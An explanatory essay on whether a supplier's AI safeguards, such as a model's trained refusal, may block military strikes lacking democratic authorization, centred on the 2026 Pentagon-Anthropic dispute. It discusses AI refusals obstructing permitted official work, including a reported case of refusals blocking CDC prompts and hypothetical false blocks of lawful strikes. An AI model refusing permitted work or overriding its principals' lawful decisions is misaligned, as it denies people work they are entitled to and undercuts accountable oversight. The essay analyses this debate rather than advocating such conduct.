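# Can an algorithm legitimately block a weapons decision without democratic authority behind it?

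## Who authorizes lethal force, and where software can stop it

An algorithmic veto is a software check that can stop or withhold lethal force that a person with authority has approved. It might be a language model that declines to rank a list of targets, a filter on the model's output, or a device inside the weapon. Weapons have long had safety devices, but armed forces now buy general-purpose AI models from private companies. Some of those companies train their models to decline certain requests and write contracts that rule out certain uses.

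In a democracy, the power to order killing in war should come from the voters, through the people they elect and the officers those people appoint. A check that a supplier builds into its software does not come from voters in this way, which raises the question of whether it can be legitimate. The question applies to any state that buys military software. Much of the evidence is American, because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) publishes many of its procedures, and because in early 2026 it argued publicly over this point with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The steps of a single strike show what a veto would interrupt.

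### One strike, from the President to the crew

Suppose analysts at an American headquarters in the Middle East have watched a workshop for a day and believe an armed group is building car bombs there. An officer asks for permission to strike the workshop before the cars leave.

That officer's authority to approve a strike comes from much higher up. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 162*, unless the President directs otherwise, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the head of a combatant command, such as the one responsible for operations in the Middle East. Section 164 lets that commander organize the chain further down, employ the forces in it and delegate command functions to subordinates. Whoever approves the strike therefore holds that power by delegation from an elected President, under a statute that elected legislators passed.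 This is democratic authority, meaning the right to decide that an official or body holds through election or through lawful delegation from those elected.

Military doctrine governs how officers use the power. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for choosing targets, the commander of a joint force issues guidance on what to attack and then approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets. This suits targets such as bridges and barracks, which staff can study for weeks. The workshop is not on the list, so it goes through a faster process called dynamic targeting. Drawing on years of advising American special operations task forces as a Navy lawyer, Huntley (2022) writes in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* that the vast majority of targeting in the previous two decades was dynamic, with decisions sometimes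 taking only minutes.

In dynamic targeting, the staff find the target, fix its position and track it. They check it against the law of war, the rules of engagement and a no-strike list, pick a weapon, and estimate the harm to civilians. Then one officer, the target engagement authority, decides whether to strike. The crew must receive and understand the order, and checks on the target's identity continue throughout the engagement.

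A request goes up to the Secretary or the President if the expected harm to civilians exceeds the limit for the region, or if the strike could set off a diplomatic row. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, according to the U.S. Army JAG Corps, target selections went from the lawyers to the head of European Command, then to the Joint Chiefs and the President, and finally to NATO. Other countries also keep high-level control over targeting. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) states that the Chief of the Defence Force needs "visibility and control" of the process because a tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect.

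American doctrine, set by the Joint Chiefs, also forbids commanders from deciding on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Commanders can use a computer model to estimate the casualties, but an officer has to weigh them when making the decision.

### Rules of engagement, and the people who can already say no

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how forces may start or continue fighting. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists policy, operational and legal purposes for them. They convey national policy to units in the field, limit operations so that a patrol does not provoke a wider fight, and keep commanders within the law. They can be stricter than the law, so a lawful strike on the workshop could still be prohibited because the President wants no bombing in that town.

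The Defense Secretary approves the standing rules of engagement, and commanders below add their own. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* cites a former Army lawyer who counted as many as nine levels below the standing rules, ending in a card that fits in a soldier's pocket. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary.

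No layer removes a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. If the cars were already driving at American troops, the senior person present might have the authority to call in the strike, often without a formal estimate of civilian harm, though the law of war would still apply. Software that refused the strike whether or not the cars were driving at the troops would take away a right of self-defense that even the Secretary's own rules preserve.

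Commanders routinely refuse strikes, since the decision is theirs, and a superior can withhold approval. Legal advisers have less power than outsiders tend to assume. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Legal AOC Integration*, military lawyers check the target's identification, compliance with the rules of engagement, and whether the right officer has approved the strike. But Huntley writes that the lawyer "does not have a veto over a commander's targeting decision". If an order is clearly unlawful, the lawyer must advise the commander to disobey it and, if the commander ignores the advice, take the matter to lawyers at higher levels, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Dangerous Precedent*.

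The operator has a narrow power, and a duty, to refuse orders. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's General Counsel, told all servicemembers in *Brief Overview of the Law of War* to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks illustrates this high bar with William Calley, the Army officer who argued after the slaughter of civilians in Vietnam that he had been following orders. Any reasonable person would have known that such an order was illegal. A soldier who merely thinks an order is tactically foolish must still carry it out. So nobody outside the chain of command has a general power to stop a lawful strike that the right officer has approved.

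These checks also depend on people whom political leaders can replace. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) report in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 without explanation. That month he told Fox News he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything". Defense One (2026) reported that in March 2026 he called for reordering the Pentagon's legal resources and functions. Former government lawyers writing in Just Security blamed a historic collapse of legal guardrails for the American strikes on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025. They also mentioned reports that the head of the regional command was leaving after voicing concern about the strikes' legality. These lawyers are critics, and their account of the commander's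 departure is second-hand. Still, such accounts help explain why some people want software that can block a decision, since no minister can fire it.

### Four places for a limit

A supplier, a weapons maker or the military itself can put a limit in four places.

| Limit | Who puts it there | Does it physically block anything? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy: a contract term on what the customer may not do | The supplier writes it and the customer agrees to it | No. The supplier can object, sue or end the contract | The two parties, by changing the contract |
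| Trained refusal: a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests | The supplier, during training | It withholds the model's output, though not with perfect consistency | Usually nobody on the spot. The supplier can train a replacement, and the user can turn to another tool |
| Runtime safeguard: separate software that watches inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the system: supplier, cloud company or military | Yes, if it has the power to intervene. Some versions only keep a record | Whoever controls its settings |
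| Interlock: a device or program inside the weapon | The weapon's maker, normally to the military's specification | Yes. The weapon does not fire | Whoever holds the key or code, if the design includes one |

In the workshop example, if the supplier's usage policy forbids the strike, the staff can break the contract and still launch the missile. If the model declines to help, they lose its analysis and perhaps some minutes, then do the work by hand. A runtime safeguard has much the same effect from outside the model. Only the interlock physically prevents the launch. A language model's refusal therefore blocks the strike only where the strike cannot go ahead without the model, which is rare for a planning aid but quite possible for a drone that the model steers.

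Public detail on how these layers work in military use is scarce. The best account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has trained behaviour, a usage policy, and runtime safeguards that sometimes intervene. But in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard only records risk scores for users' prompts and cannot affect what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. The usage policy is only a contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. After delivering a model, the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and has to train a new one to make changes.

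That leaves trained refusal as the only one of Anthropic's limits that could interrupt a military user. According to the court's record, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. The case shows that a refusal trained for the general public can get in the way of legitimate official work. The agency also needed the supplier's help to get past the refusal. That is tolerable in disease research, but a strike cell with ten minutes to decide could not wait for such help.

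Interlocks have a longer history and usually cause less argument, because the military asks for them. Many American nuclear weapons carry a coded lock called a permissive action link. It enforces higher command's authority over the crew by keeping the weapon from arming until they enter a code that higher command releases.

### Machines that check people

Most writing about AI weapons concerns the opposite arrangement, in which a person checks a machine. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human decision before every shot. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that in practice the directive has encouraged reliance on a last-minute human override, which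 he considers the least trustworthy safeguard. He imagines a report that links a threat to a white van. An operator who sees a white van has seconds to act, under stress, with no more information than the system has. Santoro reasons that if the clues that would show whether the van is the threat are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into the system beforehand.

He adds that any targeting system, human or automated, has to trade off missing threats against mistaking civilians for threats. No system can eliminate both errors. In his view, doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders should settle the balance between them before the fighting starts.

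An algorithmic veto reverses the arrangement, so that the machine checks the person, but the trade-off is the same. The software can make a false block, stopping a lawful and justified strike, or it can let through a wrongful strike, one that is unlawful or based on a mistake about the target. For a check of given accuracy, a stricter setting prevents more wrongful strikes but causes more false blocks, and somebody has to choose the setting. If a supplier's engineers choose it during training, they have made the kind of decision that Santoro assigns to doctrine and political leaders, perhaps without seeing it that way.

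### The authorization gap

An authorization gap exists when a check can block lethal action but nobody in the chain of command or in elected office gave it that power. A trained refusal is the most likely place for such a gap. The nuclear lock does not create one because the government ordered it, and neither does a safeguard that the Pentagon installs and configures for itself. A usage policy does not create one either, because it does not block anything.

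According to the court's order, cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before officials approve it for operational use. If the testers met a refusal and officials accepted the model anyway, the officials arguably authorized the refusal, much as someone who buys a car with a speed limiter accepts the limiter. They gave no such consent to a refusal that no tester triggered and that staff discover on the night of the strike. Whether buying a product delegates anything is also open to dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Authorities* gives the simplest meaning of authority as "the power to perform some act or take some action". Any working block has authority in that thin sense, but the dispute is about whether it has the right to block.

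People who argue over such checks often conflate three questions. The first is whether the check is lawful, which depends on whether the supplier or the military breaks any statute, treaty or contract by having it. The second is whether it has democratic authority, which depends on who decided to put it there. The third is whether its results justify it, which depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes. The answers can differ. A company may be within its legal rights to train a refusal that no official asked for, and that refusal may one day prevent a massacre. An elected legislature may order a filter that turns out to block mostly justified strikes.

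The last two questions rest on two ideas of legitimacy, which political scientists often call input and output legitimacy. Legitimacy by source means that the right people made the decision in the right way. Legitimacy by results means that the decision, or the practice of deciding like that, turns out well for the people it affects. An elected government that bungles a war has legitimacy by source but not much by results. Soldiers and contract lawyers tend to use a third sense of the word, lawfulness. American military doctrine mixes these senses together. Just Security quotes its definition of legitimacy as the "actual and perceived legality, morality, and rightness" of actions in the eyes of audiences at home and abroad. That definition is sensible for a commander to keep in mind, but it cannot settle a case in which legality, source and results conflict.

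### The dispute of 2026, up to 27 February

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

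Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was technical, while its objection to mass domestic surveillance was political. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that, where it is legal, the law has failed to keep up with the technology.

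The negotiators also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told a 4 December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. By his account, someone at the supplier would decide whether to grant an exception.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered an any-lawful-use clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts. By mid-February a senior official had complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the two forbidden categories had wide grey areas, and that the military could not work by negotiating case by case or by having Claude block something unexpectedly. The official also alleged that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a software firm through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played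 a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied the allegation.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei remarked that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in the other.

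He refused on 26 February, while granting that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. So neither side publicly defended the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. But Parnell would not accept a company that could "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

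At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic later challenged the designation in court.

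## The view that only accountable officials may stop a lawful strike

Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" rests on an argument that would apply to any supplier. It has four steps:

1. Soldiers kill in the public's name.
2. If officials order them to kill wrongly or foolishly, voters can remove those officials, or the elected leaders who appointed them.
3. Voters cannot remove a company or an AI model.
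4. So neither a company nor a model may block a strike that officials have lawfully ordered.

The conclusion also depends on the principle that only people whom voters can remove, directly or through elected superiors, may make binding decisions about lethal force. Supporters usually leave this principle unstated. The argument is about who may decide, so it would apply even to a model that judged strikes better than any general.

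### Who makes the argument

Hegseth put this view most bluntly in his post of 27 February, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. The post cites the President for the claim that the commander-in-chief and the American people alone will determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Hegseth and every officer below him are also unelected, but on this view he differs from Amodei because a President who answers to voters appointed him and can dismiss him. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he told Amodei, at a meeting three days before the post, that no company could object to individual uses of its product.

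Amodei conceded much of this. In his refusal, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use*, he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Both men publicly rejected the idea that a company should choose among strikes, but they disagreed about whether setting a limit in advance also amounts to making military decisions.

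Emil Michael gave the fullest version of the argument in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He told reporters that Congress writes bills, the President signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. A company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" takes over those institutions' work, he argued, and that is "not democratic." Michael said "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications".

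He later criticized trained refusals. According to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he objected on CNBC to a company's "policy preference" being "baked into the model" through its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. This complaint is more serious than the one about contracts, because an official can read a usage policy before signing it, but nobody can read a complete list of what a model will refuse.

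Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also made a practical argument. In a post quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, he called access for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering operations and troops. The argument about standing could be sound even if this claim about results were false.

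The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument in a court brief supporting the government in April 2026. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarizes the brief as arguing that decisions about fighting must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials" and that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure". After a federal judge set aside the designation in August, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

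Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, goes further and says defence companies should not go beyond the law even in choosing their customers (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). He said anyone who disagrees wants a "corporatocracy". He also backed the blacklisting of Anthropic and said he would have reacted more forcefully (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned that the government will nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry takes away white-collar jobs and also fails the military (Fortune, 2026), though this is a prediction rather than a claim about legitimacy. Both men's companies sell to the Pentagon, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

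Thayer's version is easier to defend than Luckey's. Democratic control of the armed forces does not obviously include control over whom every citizen works for. Luckey's example is Google, which withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. He says that accepting such refusals would have given technology executives more power over foreign policy than the President. But other contractors took over the work and Maven continued, so Google controlled only its own labour. The harder case is a company that sells the tool and then stops it from working. *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein as saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon "which missions it could fly".

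### The right to be wrong

The argument draws on the study of civil-military relations, where scholars usually worry about generals rather than suppliers. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain of delegation in which the public gives the government authority to govern, and the government gives the military the job of providing security by force. As a result, people who know less about war supervise people who know more. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argues from democratic theory that civilians should prevail when the two disagree. He writes that even when civilians are less expert, "they are still rightfully in charge", and that they have a right to be wrong.

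On this view, officers can estimate how many soldiers will die in a campaign, but military expertise can't settle whether the aim is worth those lives. In a democracy, the people who bear the losses elect the officials who decide. If generals could overrule a President they felt sure was mistaken, voters would lose control of that decision and have no way to correct generals who were themselves mistaken. Officers may therefore advise, warn and argue, but they must then carry out the lawful order.

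The historian Richard Kohn takes a stricter line still. War on the Rocks quotes his view that the military has no autonomy "not derived from civilian political institutions". If that holds for a general, who has sworn an oath and can face a court-martial, it is hard to see how a software supplier could have more autonomy. On Feaver's principle, even a model whose refusals turned out to be right nine times in ten would have no right to make the final decision, though the commander would have an excellent reason to read its warnings.

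The principle applies to orders that show bad judgement, but not to illegal orders, which soldiers have a duty to refuse. It also applies only to people who are already subordinates. War on the Rocks describes an extreme position that officers should not even resign in protest, because threatening to resign gives them leverage over the civilians they serve. Luckey asks something similar of companies, but a company that has signed no agreement is not in the chain of command.

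The US Constitution divides civilian control of the military between Congress and the President. Congress has the power to declare war, raise and fund armies, and make rules for the forces, but it may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The President is commander-in-chief. Suppliers have no constitutional role, which supports the argument against letting them block a lawful strike. But because Congress shares control of the military, "accountable officials" cannot mean only the President and the Pentagon.

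### Does the rule on government functions reach software that says no?

American procurement law contains a version of this principle. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) bars agencies from using contracts for "inherently governmental functions" and lists the command of military forces as an example. A 2011 policy letter includes combat among its 24 examples, according to *OFPP Issues Final Guidance on the Performance of Inherently Governmental Functions*. If blocking a strike is part of command, these rules appear to bar the government from giving a supplier a veto by contract.

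The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* identifies two tests in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's letter, one based on the nature of the function and the other on the exercise of discretion. The Office separates work that supports a decision from "making binding decisions". For instance, a contractor may draft options for a new policy, but an official must decide its final form.

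Several parts of these rules seem to fit a veto. A refusal that no officer can set aside is binding in practice. Under the regulation, officials assessing a contract are supposed to emphasize how far it restricts the discretion, responsibility or accountability of officials who use the contractor's "services or work products". Software is plausibly a work product. The procurement office also wants agencies to keep contractors from "interfering with, or undermining" official decisions. It counts a contractor's technical evaluation of bids as support only if officials have the time and knowledge to weigh the alternatives themselves. Officers with ten minutes to approve a strike may lack both the time and the knowledge to do that.

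Even so, the rule does not cover most refusals. It bars an agency from hiring a contractor to perform an inherently governmental function, and a model that refuses to rank targets is not performing one. The officers remain in command, with one fewer tool. The rule also binds the agency, whose remedy is to not sign the contract, and it does not entitle the government to a product without limits. It is less absolute than it sounds, too. The Congressional Research Service (2014) notes that even if a court found a function inherently governmental, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. Anthropic's 2025 deal was also a prototype agreement, a type that generally falls outside the regulation.

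The rule fits better where a supplier would make decisions during an operation, as with the real-time exceptions Michael described. Whoever took the Pentagon's call would have come close to making a binding decision on a military matter. The same problem would arise with a weapon that could not fire unless a supplier's model approved, with no way to override it. It does not arise when a planning aid declines a request, as long as the staff can do the work another way.

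### Who answers for a false block

Suppose the analysts were right about the workshop, but the model steering the drone blocks a strike that a commander has approved. The cars leave, and one of them kills nine soldiers at a checkpoint. If an officer had wrongly refused the strike, investigators would have a name and a record of the decision. A superior could relieve the officer, and members of Congress could question the Secretary. Nobody can discipline a model, the engineers who trained it may never have imagined such a case, and their chief executive answers to a board. O'Neill has this imbalance in mind when she accuses AI companies of wanting to be indispensable while disclaiming the responsibilities that follow.

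The supplier might still be held accountable, however, because the soldiers' families could sue it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains that in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988) the Supreme Court protected contractors from some state-law claims in narrow circumstances. The case concerned a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter because he could not open the escape hatch. The protection covers designs for which the government approved reasonably precise specifications. A refusal that no official asked for or knew about would probably fall outside it. Suppliers may therefore be most exposed to suits when no official authorized the refusal, though other doctrines could still defeat a suit over combat.

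Officials would also have to answer, because they chose to depend on the model. When M16 rifles jammed in Vietnam, a House subcommittee investigated and put much of the blame on the Army's management of the rifle. Congress could similarly ask why the Pentagon fielded a drone that one refusal could disable. But unlike a jam, a trained refusal may reflect a decision by someone at the supplier about when a weapon should fire, and voters have no control over that person. A court can award damages to the families, but that does not give the public a say in how strict the next model will be.

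Voters do have indirect power over the company, which weakens the claim that they cannot remove it. President Trump removed Anthropic from federal work with one order, but the order was difficult to carry out. Security Management reported that getting the company's products out of Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months, while operators reworked their data feeds and tested replacements. At the time, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios. A supplier's refusal has force only if the customer depends on that supplier, and the Pentagon had allowed that dependence to develop. If it had three interchangeable models, staff could switch to another when one refused. The argument about removal is therefore strongest against a sole supplier whose product is already inside the weapon.

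### Legislatures and courts are accountable too

Michael's account of democracy begins with Congress, yet Congress had passed no law on how the military may use AI. Security Management pointed out that the limits on autonomous weapons were the Pentagon's own policy, which it could change. A company that forbids such weapons therefore adds to a rule that the executive wrote for itself. The blogger John Gruber shares the worry about corporate power and asks whether elected leaders or contractors' chief executives should set defence policy. But Gruber (2026) also complains that Congress was absent throughout, even from the adoption of the name "Department of War", which only Congress can make legal. Rozenshtein, though sympathetic to the F-35 point, wrote that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive were settling the terms by haggling, "with no democratic input and no durable constraints".

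Elected officials did not all side with Hegseth, either. In *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), Sen. Mark R. Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of bullying a leading American company. One senator's statement is not binding, but it shows that the accountable officials disagreed among themselves, so an appeal to their authority could not settle what the limits should be.

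Courts also have a role. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running, because Congress had not authorized it. The commander-in-chief's need for a supplier's product did not by itself give him a right to it. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm, filed a brief for 149 former judges who argued that ordinary judicial review has no national security exception, and Thayer himself agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Judges can still be reluctant to intervene. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September 2026 had earlier warned against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime.

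The objection gives a supplier no standing, because a company that makes a rule Congress should have made has still taken Congress's place. But it does show that the executive cannot claim all the democratic authority for itself. A veto that Congress ordered over the President's opposition would have better democratic credentials than an any-lawful-use clause that a cabinet secretary wrote alone.

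### Who decides what is lawful

The argument covers only lawful strikes, and the officials who want a strike are usually the ones who decide whether it is lawful. Commanders get legal advice, but from lawyers whom Hegseth can replace. American courts seldom review individual strikes, and when a strike is kept secret, voters cannot punish officials for it.

The Pentagon's offer to Anthropic did little to meet this worry. According to CBS News, Michael said the military had proposed to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could still change those policies. Michael said, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," and refused to promise a company in writing that the military would not defend itself.

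Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody has to judge whether a strike is lawful, and that a supplier is badly placed to do it. The company has not seen the intelligence, may not know the rules of engagement and has no duty to the soldiers at risk. These are good reasons not to make the supplier the judge, but they do little to justify letting the executive judge its own case. The natural remedy would be lawyers whom the Secretary cannot dismiss at will, or more scrutiny from Congress. Until such remedies exist, "only accountable officials may stop a lawful strike" can mean in practice that only officials may stop any strike they call lawful, which goes further than Feaver's right to be wrong.

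### What the public wants

Warner also claimed that most Americans oppose unsupervised autonomous weapons. If so, a company that blocks them might be closer to the public's wishes than the officials who represent the public.

The best recent evidence is mixed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, the month before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The three non-lethal uses were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying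 targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention.

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous system least. Still, the average rating for that system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The American average was not below the middle, which is hard to reconcile with Warner's claim, though an average does not show how many people gave low ratings. The question also described a defensive system, and people might well judge an offensive one more harshly.

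Across the six uses combined, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support. Hawkish views came next, at 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted overall support, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, perhaps because they expected rival states to adopt military AI. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, so most of it was between people in the same country.

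The survey covered which uses are appropriate but not who should be able to block them. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may still want Congress rather than Anthropic to forbid them. An older survey, reported in *No Right to Be Wrong* (Krebs, Ralston and Rapport, 2021), comes closer to that question. It found in June 2019 that Americans do not accept Feaver's principle and deferred heavily to the military's judgement about when to use force. Democrats, who wanted the military to check President Trump, were more deferential to officers than Republicans were. Support for a supplier's veto might likewise depend on who is President, though the 2019 survey did not test that.

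Public support in polls does not give a company the authority to veto a strike. If majority opinion were enough to let a company block a strike, it would also be enough to let a company launch one. But elections are a blunt way to control weapons policy, because a voter who dislikes autonomous weapons has to weigh that against taxes, health care and other issues. Winning an election gives officials the authority to decide, but it does not show that the public shares their view of autonomous weapons.

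## The view that a supplier may refuse uses its product is not fit for

Anthropic answers the charge that it has seized a veto by saying that it claims no authority over the military, so it needs none from voters. On this view, it is stating what its product can safely do and selling it on those terms, and it no more needs to be elected than a manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes. The government can accept the terms, bargain over them or buy from someone else. Officers can still order the strike, and soldiers obey the same people as before.

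Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) told the appeals court that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and that Anthropic had never challenged this. If the two sides could not agree on how to work together, it said, "then they should not work together". In his statement of 26 February, Amodei had also called the choice of contractor the Pentagon's prerogative and offered to help it move to another provider without disrupting operations.

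The history of the contract supports this account. According to the brief, the Pentagon had known about the usage limits for more than a year and had accepted them. Amodei had told officials that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation, and Anthropic had proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. The lawyers added that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the Pentagon wanted and kept quiet. Michael maintained that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policy.

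### Reliability and conscience

Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits. In an email of 15 January 2026, which the court quotes, Amodei told Michael that the proposed guardrails came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The company also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Tests of Claude could confirm or refute the first reason but not the second, which is about Anthropic's own values.

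Anthropic objected to mass surveillance for both reasons. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the product. It also complained that the law has not kept up with AI, which would be a fault in the law. A model that carried out mass surveillance flawlessly would make that second problem worse, so Anthropic's knowledge of its product doesn't strengthen this part of the objection.

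The objection that AI is still too unreliable for autonomous weapons is closer to an engineering judgment, but not purely one. A system's error rate is a technical matter, and its maker may well know more about it than the buyer. But the acceptable rate depends on what happens if nobody uses the system. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for American soil, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. A commander in that position might sensibly use a system that fails one time in five, because the alternative is to let the missiles land. The same failure rate would be intolerable in a system that picks out fighters in a crowded market. Anthropic has no special knowledge of how to weigh those outcomes.

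Outsiders also have to take some of the technical claim on trust, because Amodei's public statement gives no error rates or test results. But the court lists among the undisputed facts that language models can act against their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when they work with little or no human supervision.

Conscience is in one way a stronger reason to refuse than a product's unfitness, because it does not depend on the firm being right. Democracies generally let a firm decline to make weapons without first having to prove that pacifism is correct. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that intend to serve a public purpose as well as make money. That status makes it less odd for the company to speak of its values, but it does not make the company answerable to voters. Conscience also covers only a firm's own participation, so it can justify turning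 down a contract or leaving one, but not staying inside a military system and deciding which strikes the system will support.

The reliability objection should also lapse as models improve. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted. According to Fortune (2026), he acknowledged that private companies could not go on deciding these issues in the long term. He thought Congress had to set the limits, but that it was slow. In a CBS News interview quoted by Pirate Wires, he said that in the meantime "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". That is a good reason for Congress to listen to Anthropic, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to settle the matter while Congress delays. A defender of the supplier's view would reply that Anthropic was deciding only what it would sell.

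### How far a usage limit resembles a product warning

A site manager who lifts twelve tonnes with a ten-tonne crane may void the warranty and will probably take the blame if the crane topples, but the decision is the manager's. Similarly, American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a purpose that its label does not list. If Anthropic had issued only a warning, it would have told the Pentagon that Claude was not fit to run autonomous weapons, disclaimed liability and left the choice to the generals.

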